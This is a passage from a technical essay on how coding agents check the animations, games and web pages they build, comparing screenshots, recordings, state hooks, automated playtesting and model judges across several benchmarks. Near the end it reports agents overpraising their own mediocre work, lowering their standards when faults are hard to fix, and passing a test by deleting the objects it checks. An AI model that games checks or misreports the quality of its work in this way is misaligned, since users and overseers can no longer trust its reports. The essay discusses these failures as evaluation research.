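| 3840×2160, which Claude shrinks | 4,784 | 104 | 195 |
| 1920×1080 | 2,691 | 185 | 347 |
| 1280×720 | 1,196 | 418 | 781 |
| 640×360 crop | 299 | 1,672 | 3,127 |

These figures count each picture once, but Anthropic notes that every request resends the earlier pictures along with the text. If the million tokens included everything resent, a model that took one 1920×1080 screenshot per request and kept them all would run out after about 25 screenshots, even before counting the text. In half of the training runs that Dou and colleagues analysed, the total sent and written was at least 23 times the length of the run counted once. Two hours of work and 5,500 lines of code would be hard to fit into a million tokens if resent material counted, so Karpathy's figure probably leaves it out. A harness can also drop old pictures from the conversation.

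On the looser count, 185 full-size screenshots would be plenty by the standards of web work. The successful runs that Sun and colleagues collected used 30 to 40 images each on average, including views of the design. Most of the budget would go to recapturing every view. If the model looked at eight full-size views after every edit, half the budget would last for 23 edits. At 1280×720 it would last for 52, and a script that passed on only the changed views would make it last much longer.

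A close look at one house takes few tokens by comparison. Four pictures of Bag End at 1280×720, one from each side, would have used 4,784 tokens. That is less than half a percent of the budget, so the model almost certainly had room for them.

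## Checking movement: stills, frame sequences and recordings

Screenshots miss whatever happens between them, even if each one is sharp, current and taken from the right camera. Suppose the model takes a still every 0.5 seconds, and a lantern at Bilbo's party flickers off for 0.2 seconds. If the flicker is equally likely to start at any moment, there is a 40% chance (0.2 / 0.5) that a still catches it, and a 60% chance that the lantern looks fine in every still.

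Stills can also misrepresent regular movement. If stills are taken every 0.5 seconds and a leg swings forward and back in the same time, every still shows the leg at the same point, so it looks motionless. A wheel that turns once every 0.6 seconds makes five-sixths of a turn between stills, which looks the same as a sixth of a turn the other way, so the wheel seems to roll slowly backwards. Getting the direction right takes more than two stills per turn.

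The leg in the earlier walking example takes 1.6 seconds to swing forward and back, so it would appear in about three stills per cycle, which is enough to see that it moves. The sliding foot would be much harder to spot, because its forward and backward slips cancel out over each step.

Some movements start and finish between two stills. An apple takes 0.49 seconds to fall 1.2 metres, so one still could show it on the branch and the next on the grass. The two stills would look the same whether the apple accelerated properly, fell at a constant speed or jumped there in a single frame. For the same reason, two stills may not show whether Bilbo fades out or vanishes at once.

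### Capturing more of the movement

The obvious remedy is to take more stills, which costs more tokens. The table uses Claude's rate of 299 tokens for a 640×360 picture.

| Stills per second | Chance of catching a 0.2-second flicker | Chance of catching a flash that lasts one frame at 30 fps | Tokens for one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 7% | 35,880 |
| 4 | 80% | 13% | 71,760 |
| 8 | 100% | 27% | 143,520 |
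| 16 | 100% | 53% | 287,040 |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 538,200 |

Even at this small size, looking once at every frame of a minute-long scene would use more than half of Karpathy's million tokens. Eight stills per second would use about a seventh of those tokens and would always capture the lantern.

Sampling sparsely first, then densely around the moments when something changes, uses fewer tokens than sampling densely throughout. *VibeVideoAgent* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, watches a coding agent's drafts and returns short written findings. It can index a whole video at one frame per second. To find a particular event, it scans sparsely and then looks again at up to two promising stretches at 8 frames per second. Covering a minute of video at one frame per second and two two-second stretches at 8 takes 92 frames, or about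 27,500 tokens at the rate above.

If the sparse scan misses an event, the agent may never examine it closely. An agent that wrote the animation itself has an advantage because it can check its code for when each event starts and take stills around those times.

A contact sheet of successive frames makes a movement easier to follow, but the agent still needs full-size frames for small details.

A recording keeps every frame, so the agent can go back to the ones it needs. Ji, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) recorded web animations in a headless browser for *Animation2Code*, a study of models that recreate such animations. Their software controls the animation's clock, moving it forward by a thirtieth of a second, saving the frame and repeating, so a slow computer doesn't lose any frames. But the recording plays smoothly even if the live scene stutters on a visitor's machine, so an agent can't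 use it to check for stuttering.

Recording also takes time. In *VibeVideoBench*, Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked nine agent systems to make 239 videos with code, allowing an hour per video. They found that capturing a video frame by frame in a browser could take 5 to 35 minutes. Of the 224 runs that ended without a playable video, 169 had started the final render too late, run it too slowly or never started it. An agent that recorded its whole scene after every edit would soon use up the two hours that Karpathy's run took, so short clips of the parts that changed are more practical.

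A script can extend the earlier checks by calculation to speeds by logging each object's position in every frame and multiplying the change between frames by 30, the number of frames per second. If Bilbo jumps five units in one frame, his calculated speed is 150 units per second. Logging the lantern's brightness would catch its flicker every time, without using any image tokens.

Software can also run general checks on the finished video. *Video-Coder* (2026) describes a harness for Blender animations that gives the model a few evenly spaced frames and automatic warnings if the video is static, a frame is empty or an object leaves the view. Zheng and colleagues' system measures the longest run of frozen frames. It also compares the first frame with the last, which matters if the video is meant to loop.

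With native video input, a model takes the video file itself but may not see every frame. In *VibeVideoBench*, two of the judge models receive the whole file, but at 4 frames per second, or fewer if the video is longer than two and a half minutes. At 4 frames per second, they would still miss the lantern's flicker one time in five.

### Recreating pages that move

In *AnimWeb-Bench*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reproduce movement they have seen. They collected 124 real pages from a web-design showcase and recorded each page's opening animation at 30 frames per second. The recordings average about six seconds. Almost all the pages combine several kinds of animation, such as sliding, fading and text that appears letter by letter. A model receives the recording and the page's images, icons and embedded videos, and must write a single file that looks and moves like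 the original.

Software then scores the copy on eight measures, four for appearance and four for movement. To score appearance, it finds the moments when the original page has settled, matches them to moments in the copy, and compares the layout, text, colours and overall look. To score movement, it detects the components on the page (buttons, pictures, blocks of text) in every frame and links their positions into paths. It pairs the paths in the two videos, then compares the components' position, size, velocity and look along each path. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

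The velocity score is the average of two numbers. One is the cosine of the angle between the two directions of travel, and the other is the slower speed divided by the faster. If the average is negative, the score is set to zero. A picture that slides in the correct direction at half the correct speed scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. If it moves at the correct speed but at right angles to the correct path, it scores 0.5. If it should move and doesn't, it scores 0.

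The position score is lenient, since a component half a screen's width from its proper place still gets 0.65. But a component missing from the copy, or appearing at the wrong time, loses points on all four movement measures. Low scores therefore probably come from missing components and bad timing more than from slightly wrong paths.

The table averages the four appearance scores and the four movement scores for each model. Models that couldn't take video received stills at 2 frames per second. Every model had one attempt and no chance to look at its own page.

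| Model | Input | Appearance | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Stills | 0.776 | 0.402 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Stills | 0.715 | 0.343 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Stills | 0.678 | 0.325 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stills | 0.665 | 0.310 |
| Kimi K3 | Video | 0.673 | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.7 | Stills | 0.623 | 0.271 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Stills | 0.645 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Stills | 0.590 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Video | 0.583 | 0.257 |
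| GLM 5.3 Flash | Video | 0.580 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Video | 0.510 | 0.193 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Video | 0.529 | 0.193 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro | Video | 0.484 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Video | 0.413 | 0.144 |

The software calculates appearance and movement scores differently, so the gap between the two columns doesn't prove that movement is harder. The differences between pages are better evidence. The models' average velocity score was 0.33 on pages where components only appear or fade in and 0.19 on pages where something travels or rotates, while the appearance scores differed much less. On one page, two clusters of photographs should have rotated in opposite corners, but Claude Fable 5.1 merged them into a single strip that faded in and drifted across the screen.

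The scores also agree fairly well with human judgement. Five people compared eight of the models with Qwen3.8 Max on 50 pages, without knowing which model had made which page. Their preferences correlated with the eight measures at 0.67 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Native video input didn't give models an obvious advantage. Six of the seven models that received video averaged lower on movement than every model that received stills. Those six also did poorly on appearance, so they may be weaker at writing web pages, and the result doesn't show that video is worse than stills.

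A fairer test is to give one model both kinds of input, as Ji and colleagues did with the older Gemini 3 Flash on 214 short web animations. Their movement score, which compares the direction and speed of tracked points, was 0.295 with video at 2 frames per second and 0.301 with stills at the same rate. With video, the score rose to 0.321 at 16 frames per second and fell to 0.309 at 24. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 0.287 to 0.294 when it received 8 stills per second instead of 2, while GPT-5.4 got slightly worse.

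So the models had trouble even when the frames contained most of the movement. They may have misread the movement, or understood it and failed to write code for it; the test doesn't show which. Most of the animations also had no sudden changes, so extra frames may have added little. They might help more in a scene full of brief glitches.

### Agents that choose their own frames

Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested three coding agents, which could run commands and revise their code. Each agent received either the 2 fps stills or the video file. The table compares each agent with the same underlying model making a single attempt.

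| Agent and model | With stills | With the video file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | Lower on all eight measures | 7.9% to 21.7% higher on all eight |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.8 Max | 4.3% to 24.7% higher on all eight | 9.7% to 36.1% higher on all eight |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Lower on six | Lower on seven |

The Claude Code row is the most relevant here because it used Opus 5, the same model as Karpathy's test. Opus 5 had no native video input in this test, so the agent had to extract stills from the file. It could choose how many to take and from which moments, for example by sampling densely around a transition. The improvement probably came from that freedom.

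It is less clear why Claude Code did worse than plain Opus 5 when both had the same stills. Claude Code may have skipped some, because an agent finds the stills as files in a folder and has to decide which to open, while a model making a single attempt is given them all.

Video helps, but leaves a lot of room for improvement. Opus 5 alone scored 0.205 for velocity. Even with the largest gain of any measure, 21.7%, Claude Code would have reached only 0.249.

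Codex did poorly even with the video file. According to its logs, it often tiled extracted frames into contact sheets, for example nine to an image, and worked from those without opening the individual frames. Zhang, Li and colleagues thought this might be the reason, so they added an instruction to inspect each frame at full size as well. This raised the movement scores by 11.6% to 15.6% and the appearance scores by 7.3% to 22.0%.

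They then added a tool that recorded the page Codex had made, so that Codex could compare its animation with the original and revise the code. Movement scores rose by a further 4.0% to 7.0%, while appearance scores barely changed (-0.3% to 2.5%). That makes sense, because a recording mainly adds information about timing and motion.

Zhang, Li and colleagues describe these two settings as diagnostic. They wrote the frame-inspection instruction after studying how Codex failed on this benchmark, then tested it on the same benchmark. The result is good evidence that poor visual inspection limited Codex's performance there, but the instruction might help less on other pages or with another agent.

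Full-size frames helped Codex see the original, whereas the recording helped it see its own work, which is the part Karpathy complained about. Even the 4% to 7% gain may overstate how much better recordings are than screenshots. In the one execution log that Zhang, Li and colleagues describe, Codex without the recording tool submitted its first version without looking at it, so some of the gain may have come simply from looking at the page.

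With both additions, Codex overtook GPT-6 Sol on all eight measures and Claude Fable 5.1 on six. It still trailed GPT-6 Astra on most measures, even though Astra had only 2 fps stills and one attempt, so a better model made more difference than better feedback.

### Recording games and films in progress

*GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared screenshots and recordings more directly. The benchmark has 333 tasks, made from online tutorials, in the free game engine Godot. In one task, the agent has to give a character its running and idling animations from a folder of images. The reference solutions change an average of 114 lines across about five files. To succeed, the agent has to pass tests inside the engine, which check such things as which animation is playing or whether an object is in view.

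They added two kinds of feedback. A screenshot tool gave the agent a picture of the Godot editor, including the scene and its tree of objects, and a set of instructions explained how to record the running game. The agents usually used a script to turn the recording into stills, as Claude Code did with the web pages. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median cost per task, with each model running in its maker's own harness.

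| Model | No added feedback | Editor screenshots | Recordings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% ($0.17) | 15.6% ($0.19) | 18.6% ($0.22) | 16.5% ($0.19) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.9% ($0.28) | 37.8% ($0.42) | 43.2% ($0.61) | 39.0% ($0.58) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4% ($0.06) | 45.4% ($0.06) | 46.9% ($0.08) | 44.1% ($0.10) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.8% ($0.24) | not tested | not tested | 34.8% ($0.40) |
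| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% ($0.16) | not tested | not tested | 52.0% ($0.52) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.1% ($0.20) | not tested | not tested | 53.8% ($0.27) |

All three models tested with recordings and screenshots separately scored higher with recordings. They also scored higher with recordings alone than with both, perhaps because the extra images distracted the agents. One percentage point is about three tasks, so the small differences could be chance. GPT-5.4 Mini's 6.3-point gain is about 21 tasks and less likely to be chance. In OpenHands, a harness that works with models from different companies, adding both kinds of feedback changed five models' scores by at most about two points, and two of those scores fell.

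Only part of the advantage of recordings comes from showing movement. They also show what the game's camera sees, which the editor screenshot doesn't. The recording instructions included a command for capturing a single picture of the running game, which an agent could have used to find a badly aimed camera without looking at any movement. So the comparison is between pictures of the editor and pictures or videos of the game.

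Chi and colleagues also used a language model to classify the failures of their four best configurations, allowing more than one cause per failure. Objects were missing or attached to the wrong parent in 63.4% of failures, and the animation, direction or sequence of frames was wrong in 17.8%. A wrong parent is one possible cause of the floating windows in Karpathy's scene, and an agent can find that error without a recording.

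These models are now old, and there don't seem to be published scores for newer ones on this benchmark. The system from Zheng and colleagues, which they tested on the 239 video tasks of *VibeVideoBench*, is more informative about newer models. The agents in their comparison group could already look at their own work, and Diao and colleagues found that agents viewed their own frames in 95% of runs. The comparison is therefore closer to Karpathy's situation than one in which the agent sees nothing.

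AI judges scored the finished videos from 1 to 5. With the second model watching the drafts, the overall score for Claude Opus 5.5, a successor to the model Karpathy used, rose from 4.03 to 4.43. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 4.03 to 4.27 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 3.97 to 4.10. One of the two judges was the Gemini model that had watched the drafts, which could bias the result. The other judge's score for Opus 5.5 also rose, but by less, from 3.91 to 4.25.

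Opus 5.5 improved by 0.39 for timing and motion, but also by 0.33 for visual quality and 0.56 for sound and its synchronisation with the picture. By default, the second model checked requirements at only 2 frames per second, so much of the benefit presumably came from something other than seeing fast movement. It could also process the soundtrack, and it answered specific questions about whether the draft met the brief. The system also made the agent plan its checks, although most of the gain remained in a smaller test without that step.

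The models didn't always fix the faults that were found. When Opus 5.5 changed its code and asked for a comparison with the earlier draft, the second model judged the fault resolved 58.3% of the time. The rate for Sonnet 5.5 was 42.5%, and its repairs often failed because it rewrote whole scripts instead of changing the faulty part. Its sound and timing improved, but it met 94.6% of the detailed requirements, down from 96.4%.

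Viewing more images doesn't reliably mean better work either. Across the nine systems that Diao and colleagues tested, the number of images an agent viewed had almost no correlation with the quality of its videos. GPT-6 Astra viewed a median of three images per run and had the best scores, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash viewed 35. Nine systems are too few to rule out a moderate link. A strong model may also need to look less because it makes fewer mistakes, so extra looking could still help within a single system.

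### Does the screenshot limit explain the errors?

Karpathy's explanation is partly right. A model that works only from occasional screenshots will miss some faults in movement, and several agents did better when they could record their work or choose their own frames.

But this limit probably didn't cause most of the errors people noticed in the scene. A single still from the side would show the floating windows, and Bilbo's magical disappearance seems to be a matter of interpretation. Viewers didn't report sliding feet, flickering lights or other faults that only a sequence would reveal. Such faults may well exist, but nobody seems to have counted them.

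Opus 5 was also less restricted than the word "screenshots" suggests. It had the running program, so unless the harness prevented it, it could have paused the scene and captured any moment. That is closer to Claude Code with the video file than to Claude Code with a fixed set of stills. In that case, the obstacles were the tokens and time that dense sampling takes, and the model's ability to decide where to look. Karpathy's wording, "efficiently and natively", is consistent with this, but the shorter version in The Decoder is too strong because it attributes the problem to the screenshots alone.

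Native video input might make checking more convenient, but it probably wouldn't have fixed the scene on its own. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well with stills as with video at the same frame rate, and even at higher frame rates its copies moved quite differently from the originals.

*AnimWeb-Bench* supplies a video of the correct result, so an agent can compare its own recording with the original. Karpathy's test has no such video, which is a good reason not to apply the benchmark's percentages to it directly. A recording of Bilbo walking across the Shire shows how he moves, but the model has to judge for itself whether the movement is right. *ManimCode* (2026), which describes a small model trained to criticise and revise its own educational animations, treats the lack of a reference as normal in this kind of work.

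Zhang, Li and colleagues also didn't test Opus 5 with recordings of its own page. Only Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had that tool. Opus 5's improvement of 7.9% to 21.7% came when it was given a video of the original page, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would check its own animation. And their task was to copy about six seconds of a web page, whereas Karpathy asked for a new 3D scene with characters and a story.

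A direct test would give Opus 5 the same passage many times with the same total token budget, half the time with ordinary screenshots and half the time with recordings it could sample as it liked. The equal budget matters because feedback uses tokens that could go to another attempt. Olausson and colleagues, cited in *ManimCode*, found that a model repairing its own code often gains little over trying again with the same budget. People who didn't know which scenes had used recordings could then count the faults, separating those visible in a single still from those visible only in motion. If Karpathy's explanation is right, recordings should mainly reduce the faults visible only in motion, while faults visible in a still, such as floating windows, would probably be about as common as with screenshots.

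## Checking interactive work by operating it

A recording shows how a scene moves when nobody touches it, but many faults in a game or an interactive page appear only after someone presses something. A button can have the right size, colour and position and still do nothing. *Rendering-in-the-Loop* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists typical faults of this kind in web pages: a button with no working code behind it, a click that leads to the wrong state, a picture that fails to load, and a layout that breaks after an action.

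The order of the inputs matters too. In one of the games that Opus 4.6 wrote for METR, the shop wrongly let the player remove a card twice in one visit. Removing a single card would not have revealed the bug. Ten presses on three buttons allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences, so an agent has to choose which ones to try.

Karpathy's scene is mainly a film, so this stage mattered less there. But playing games was half of the weakness he described, and the custom game worlds he imagined would depend on it.

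### Setting up the test

Suppose the scene were a game in which pressing E near the door of Bag End opens it.

The agent first lists what a user can do and what should happen as a result. It should base the list on the request, because a test based on the code may only confirm what the code already does. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives each test a starting state, a short series of inputs and an expected result. Here, Bilbo stands 1.5 units from the closed door, the script presses E once, and a second later the door should have turned 90 degrees. One rule may need several tests. If Bilbo's reach is two units, a second test can check that pressing E from 2.1 units away does nothing.

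Next, the agent adds state hooks, which are functions that let a test read or set values inside the program. One hook might return the door's angle, and another might move Bilbo to the door. Hooks that set values need care because they can create situations no player could reach.

A hook can also be temporary. Willison describes how Claude Fable 5, while working on a faulty text box, added a script to the page that measured the box's width and the screen's pixel ratio. The script sent the numbers to a small server, which saved them in a file the agent could read.

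The test script then sends real key presses and clicks through Playwright, because calling the door-opening function directly would skip the code that listens for the key, which may be the broken part. After each step, the script waits for the state to change, reads the hooks and takes a screenshot. It needs both the hooks and the screenshot because the program may record the door as open while the door on the screen stays shut.

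Finally, it repeats the steps at other screen sizes, with touch as well as a mouse. When this reveals a fault, Willison's *Agentic manual testing* has the agent write an automated test that fails because of the fault, then fix the code until the test passes. If a later edit brings the fault back, the test will fail again.

### Raccoon Heist

Karpathy published no log, but *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes a comparable run from the same week that has a public transcript. Willison gave the model a game description and a picture that AI models had made in 2022, and asked for a 3D browser game that works on phones. He told it to make the game fun and not to ask him for design decisions, and Fable chose three.js.

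The player is a raccoon who steals coins, fish and doughnuts at night and carries them back to a dumpster while avoiding guards. After building a first version, the agent opened it through Playwright and took screenshots at desktop and phone widths. The raccoon was invisible at phone widths, and the agent fixed that.

Checking the guard dog took more than a screenshot. The dog appears on the third night and wanders until the raccoon comes within 12 units. It then follows the raccoon's scent, giving up once the raccoon is 17 units away. The agent used a hook to put the raccoon six units from the dog. Two seconds later it logged the details of both animals and the state of the game. After another three seconds it logged the dog and the game again and took a screenshot, which shows the raccoon and the dog overlapping and a message that the player has been caught.

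But that message says a guard caught the raccoon. The agent's notes say the messages now differ for guards, headlights and the dog, so the agent may have noticed the mismatch and corrected it. A guard may also have caught the raccoon before the dog did. The notes list the dog's wandering, tracking and capture as verified, but not its giving up. Moving the raccoon 18 units away during a chase would have tested that.

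The dog's code also has an animation fault that this test couldn't catch. Each leg rotates around its own middle, like the badly hung leg in the earlier example, so at full swing its top is about 0.1 units out of place. That is nearly a third of the leg's 0.34-unit length, but players probably won't notice it on such a small dog.

Testing also uncovered two more serious bugs. One made the canvas twice its proper size on phones. Phone screens have several physical pixels for each unit of length on a web page. If that ratio is 2 and the page is 390 units wide, three.js draws a picture 780 pixels wide and sets the canvas's displayed width to 390. A line in the game erased that setting, so the canvas took up 780 units and only a quarter of the picture fitted on the screen. On a desktop monitor with a ratio of 1, the two widths are equal and the bug has no effect, even in a narrow window. The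 test browser has to imitate the phone's pixel ratio to reveal the bug.

The other bug was an invisible layer over the "next night" button. The star rating on the win screen used the same style name as the title screen's full-screen layer of stars, so it stretched over the whole screen and blocked every tap. A screenshot could still look perfect, and a script that triggered the button from inside the page would have passed, because that method ignores anything on top of the button. A tap at the button's position hits the layer, as a player's finger would.

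The agent fixed both bugs and added tests for them, but it missed a fault visible without playing the game. The title picture shows a raccoon holding a gold coin, but on desktop the page crops the picture to its top third, which cuts out the raccoon. The agent had called the picture gorgeous. It may have been looking at the image file rather than the finished title screen.

### Setting the state or playing from the start

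Moving the raccoon to the dog meant the agent didn't have to wait. Jia and colleagues measured how much such shortcuts help on 100 browser games that Opus 4.6 had written. For each requirement, an agent read the game's code, set the variables to the starting state needed for the test, performed a short action and judged the result. For comparison, another agent played the game normally, and a harness kept sending it back until it had judged every requirement or run out of retries. Three experts also played each game, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

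When GPT-5.4 tested games by setting their state, it agreed with the experts on 92.2% of requirements and took 443 seconds per game. When it tested them through normal play, it agreed on 58.8% and took 7,356 seconds, about as long as Opus 5 spent on Karpathy's whole scene. Setting the state was faster partly because many short tests ran at once. Without the harness to make it continue, the playing agent stopped after checking a few easy requirements and agreed with the experts on 1.1% of requirements.

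The published scores imply that the experts passed about 81% of the requirements, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed with them 81% of the time, which makes the 92.2% agreement less impressive. The scores also imply that setting the state caught roughly three-fifths of the real failures with GPT-5.4 and half with Opus 4.6. The method passes any requirement that no test contradicts, so a missing test counts as a pass. Normal play was slow and often didn't reach what it had to check, but its passes were more reliable. The experts agreed with 96.8% of them, compared with 91.2% for setting the state.

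Setting the state also can't show that a player could reach it. Maniar and Banatt (2026), of Riot Games, point out in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* that a quest may be logically sound but require an object behind an impassable wall. Their agent plays an unpublished role-playing game from the beginning, without a walkthrough. It can finish the main quest in a run of 45 minutes or more, at a median cost of $0.69 with the small model GPT-5.6 Luna.

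They also planted 48 bugs in the game's quests. GPT-6 Astra found 31 of them, along with 11 bugs that nobody had planted. A coding agent turned one successful run into a script that completes the whole game in 7.6 minutes without a language model, so developers can cheaply rerun it after later changes.

This agent mostly uses commands such as "talk to this character", and the game handles the walking and the dialogue box. So it could finish a game even if the key for talking didn't work. A thorough test would use state hooks to check individual rules, ordinary key presses and clicks to check every control, and at least one complete run from the start.

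### Giving the results back to the agent

An agent still has to turn these findings into a better program. Guo and colleagues tested this with a system that recreates interactive web pages from an instruction, pictures and a demonstration video. It replays the demonstrated actions on the new page through Playwright and takes a screenshot after each one that succeeds. If an action fails, it skips the rest, because a real user would be stuck too. A page that fails at the fourth of ten actions gets 3 out of 10 for interaction, even if the last six would have worked.

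The system averages this score with one for visual similarity and keeps the best version so far. A second model, Kimi K2.6, compares the results with the demonstration and suggests fixes, and the coding model edits the page. They repeat this for three rounds. The table gives the scores on 113 tasks for a single attempt and after the three rounds.

| Coding model | Interaction | Appearance | Overall |
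|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.9 → 63.4 | 66.7 → 71.6 | 55.6 → 65.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 → 58.2 | 68.9 → 74.1 | 55.7 → 63.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.3 → 46.9 | 54.7 → 58.4 | 40.4 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with extra training | 36.1 → 53.9 | 58.5 → 66.0 | 42.8 → 57.5 |

The extra training used synthetic web pages. Guo and colleagues replayed the intended actions on each page and discarded it if any action failed, which removed about a third of the pages.

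Replaying the actions seems to account for only part of the large gains. Guo and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn, using the small Qwen model without extra training. With no browser results for the second model and no rule for keeping the best version, the overall score was still 47.1, which kept about two-thirds of the improvement. This is presumably because Kimi K2.6 is a much stronger model and its advice helps even without the browser results. Keeping the best version added 1.8 points, almost all from interaction, because it stopped later edits from ruining pages that worked. The browser results added 1.4 points, mostly through better appearance.

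The system also had a demonstration to replay, and the benchmark scores pages on the same kind of action sequence. An agent starting from a paragraph of Tolkien has to write its own list of actions.

*WebVIA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could supply part of that list. An agent tries the controls on a page and builds a graph of the states it finds and the actions that connect them. It explores further only where an action reveals new controls. *WebVIA* uses the graph of an original page to choose tasks for testing a copy. An agent could also explore its own program this way to find dead buttons and screens with no way out, but it wouldn't find out that a whole feature was missing.

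*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates finding faults in desktop programs from fixing them. A planning agent assigns the work, a second agent launches the program and clicks and types in it, and a third edits the code. The researchers collected 984 tasks, each with screenshots of a real application and a written instruction. A program passes only if every step of its test script succeeds, and the scripts average about nine steps. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for games, with a playtester that returns its observations and suggested fixes to the coding agent.

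| Version, all with Gemini 3 Flash | Programs that passed | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 21.7% | $0.015 |
| Agents debug from text only | 24.8% | $0.135 |
| One agent sees and operates the program | 27.6% | $0.196 |
| The agent fixing the code also gets a screenshot of the fault | 28.3% | $0.206 |

Seeing and operating the program added about 28 passes out of 984. The agent began doing both at once, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Giving the fixing agent a screenshot added about six passes, so a written description of a fault was apparently almost enough to fix it. GPT-5.2 passed 27.0% in a single attempt at $0.175 per program, so paying for a better model worked about as well as paying for the feedback.

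### Whether it works, feels right and is any good

Automated play is a good way to check whether a control works, as long as someone has specified what the control should do. GameDevBench uses tests of this kind.

A working control can still feel wrong. If Bilbo starts walking 12 frames after the player presses a key, the delay at 60 frames per second is 0.2 seconds, and the game will probably feel sluggish. A script can measure the delay, but people have to decide how much is too much for a particular game. An agent that studies a screenshot for several seconds before it sends the next key can't tell from its own play whether the delay would bother a player.

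*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared automated scores with people's preferences. Four agents were given 108 written specifications for browser games, most of them in 3D. One set of tests checked the rules. To assess playability, an agent played each game and recorded short bursts of frames. A judge model used these frames to rate how clearly the game responded and whether the player would know what to do next. People then played pairs of games without knowing which agent had made them. The last column gives each agent's expected win rate against an average opponent.

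| Agent's model | Rules | Playability | People's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra were nearly tied on the rules and close on playability, but people strongly preferred Astra's games. Kimi's games also scored well above GLM's on playability, but people disagreed with that ranking. Bai and colleagues note that their recordings are short and silent, whereas people played whole sessions. In 86% of the games, menus and transitions scored better than controls, which suggests that responsive controls are harder to build.

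Bai and colleagues attribute the preference for the two GPT models' games to testing in the running game, but their figures only partly support this. Kimi and GLM spent about 63% of their debugging commands on checks that never draw a frame, while the GPT models mostly ran full builds with tests. But live browser checks made up a larger share of the commands for Kimi and GLM (17% and 21%) than for the GPT models (8% and 11%). Four agents are also too few to separate the effect of testing habits from other differences between the models.

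Judging whether a game is good is mostly up to people. Willison found *Raccoon Heist* impressive as a starting point but very easy and fairly boring. Once players have collected everything, they have nothing to do until dawn. The original description was of a team of raccoons, but the other two just stand beside the dumpster. Willison (2026), in *Moonlight & Mayhem*, gave the same prompt to GPT-5.6 Sol and got a much better game, in which the player rescues two fellow raccoons from a museum and stacks them up to steal a golden sardine. That game also had the more obvious fault, the giant eyeballs.

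Automated play can still detect some causes of boredom. A script could have measured how long the player waits for dawn with nothing left to collect. Eleven of the 48 bugs that Maniar and Banatt planted were design problems. In one, an item that should drop half the time drops 0.5% of the time, so a player needs 200 attempts on average instead of two. An agent can report that as tedious without knowing the intended rate. Maniar and Banatt don't claim that an agent can replace human taste, but they hope that handing over routine checks will give people more time to improve the game.

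## Judging the result and reporting what was not checked

Once an agent has its pictures, measurements and test results, a judge has to decide whether the scene is good enough to hand over. The judge can be the model that wrote the code, a separate model that hasn't followed the work, a fixed set of tests, or a person.

### Models as judges

The model can easily judge its own scene because it already has the pictures, but it tends to be too generous. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), an engineer at Anthropic reports that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test could show that they were wrong. A model may also see what it meant to make instead of what is in the picture. If it wrote code to make Bilbo vanish by magic, it will take a picture of an empty path as success.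 And because it sets its own standard, it can lower that standard when a fault is hard to fix.

The engineer therefore added a separate evaluator. It opened and operated the program through Playwright, then graded it against criteria that it and the builder had agreed before any coding. At first it was a poor tester. It found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work, and it rarely tried unusual cases. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Correcting the evaluator was still much easier than getting the builder to criticise itself.

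As a test, the engineer asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making 2D games, once with a single agent and once with the full system. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, and its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system took six hours and cost $200. Its game worked, although the character could overlap with a platform and a high wall blocked the way. The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator, because the full system also had a planning agent that expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features. The budgets also differed, since $200 would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent.

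A later run with Opus 4.6, which produced a program for composing and mixing music, shows where the money went.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First version | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| Three rounds of evaluation | 25 minutes | $10.39 |
| Two rounds of repairs | 1 hour 13 minutes | $42.77 |

The evaluator took only 8% of the total, but the repairs based on its feedback took another 34%. In the same proportions, a $10 budget like Karpathy's would leave about $5.70 for planning and the first version.

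The evaluator found some serious gaps, such as a record button that recorded nothing, but it was little help with the music itself because Claude can't hear. A second copy of a model lacks any sense the builder lacks and probably shares many of its beliefs, so it might well approve of Bilbo's magic too.

A builder can also start designing to suit the evaluator's taste. When the criteria described the best designs as "museum quality", the designs began to look alike. The engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one, which is a good reason to keep every version.

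### Fixed tests and people

Fixed tests are easy to rerun and apply the same standard each time. But they miss anything that nobody thought to test, and an agent can pass them without doing what the user wanted. For example, if a test checks that every window is within 0.01 units of a wall, an agent can pass it by deleting the windows.

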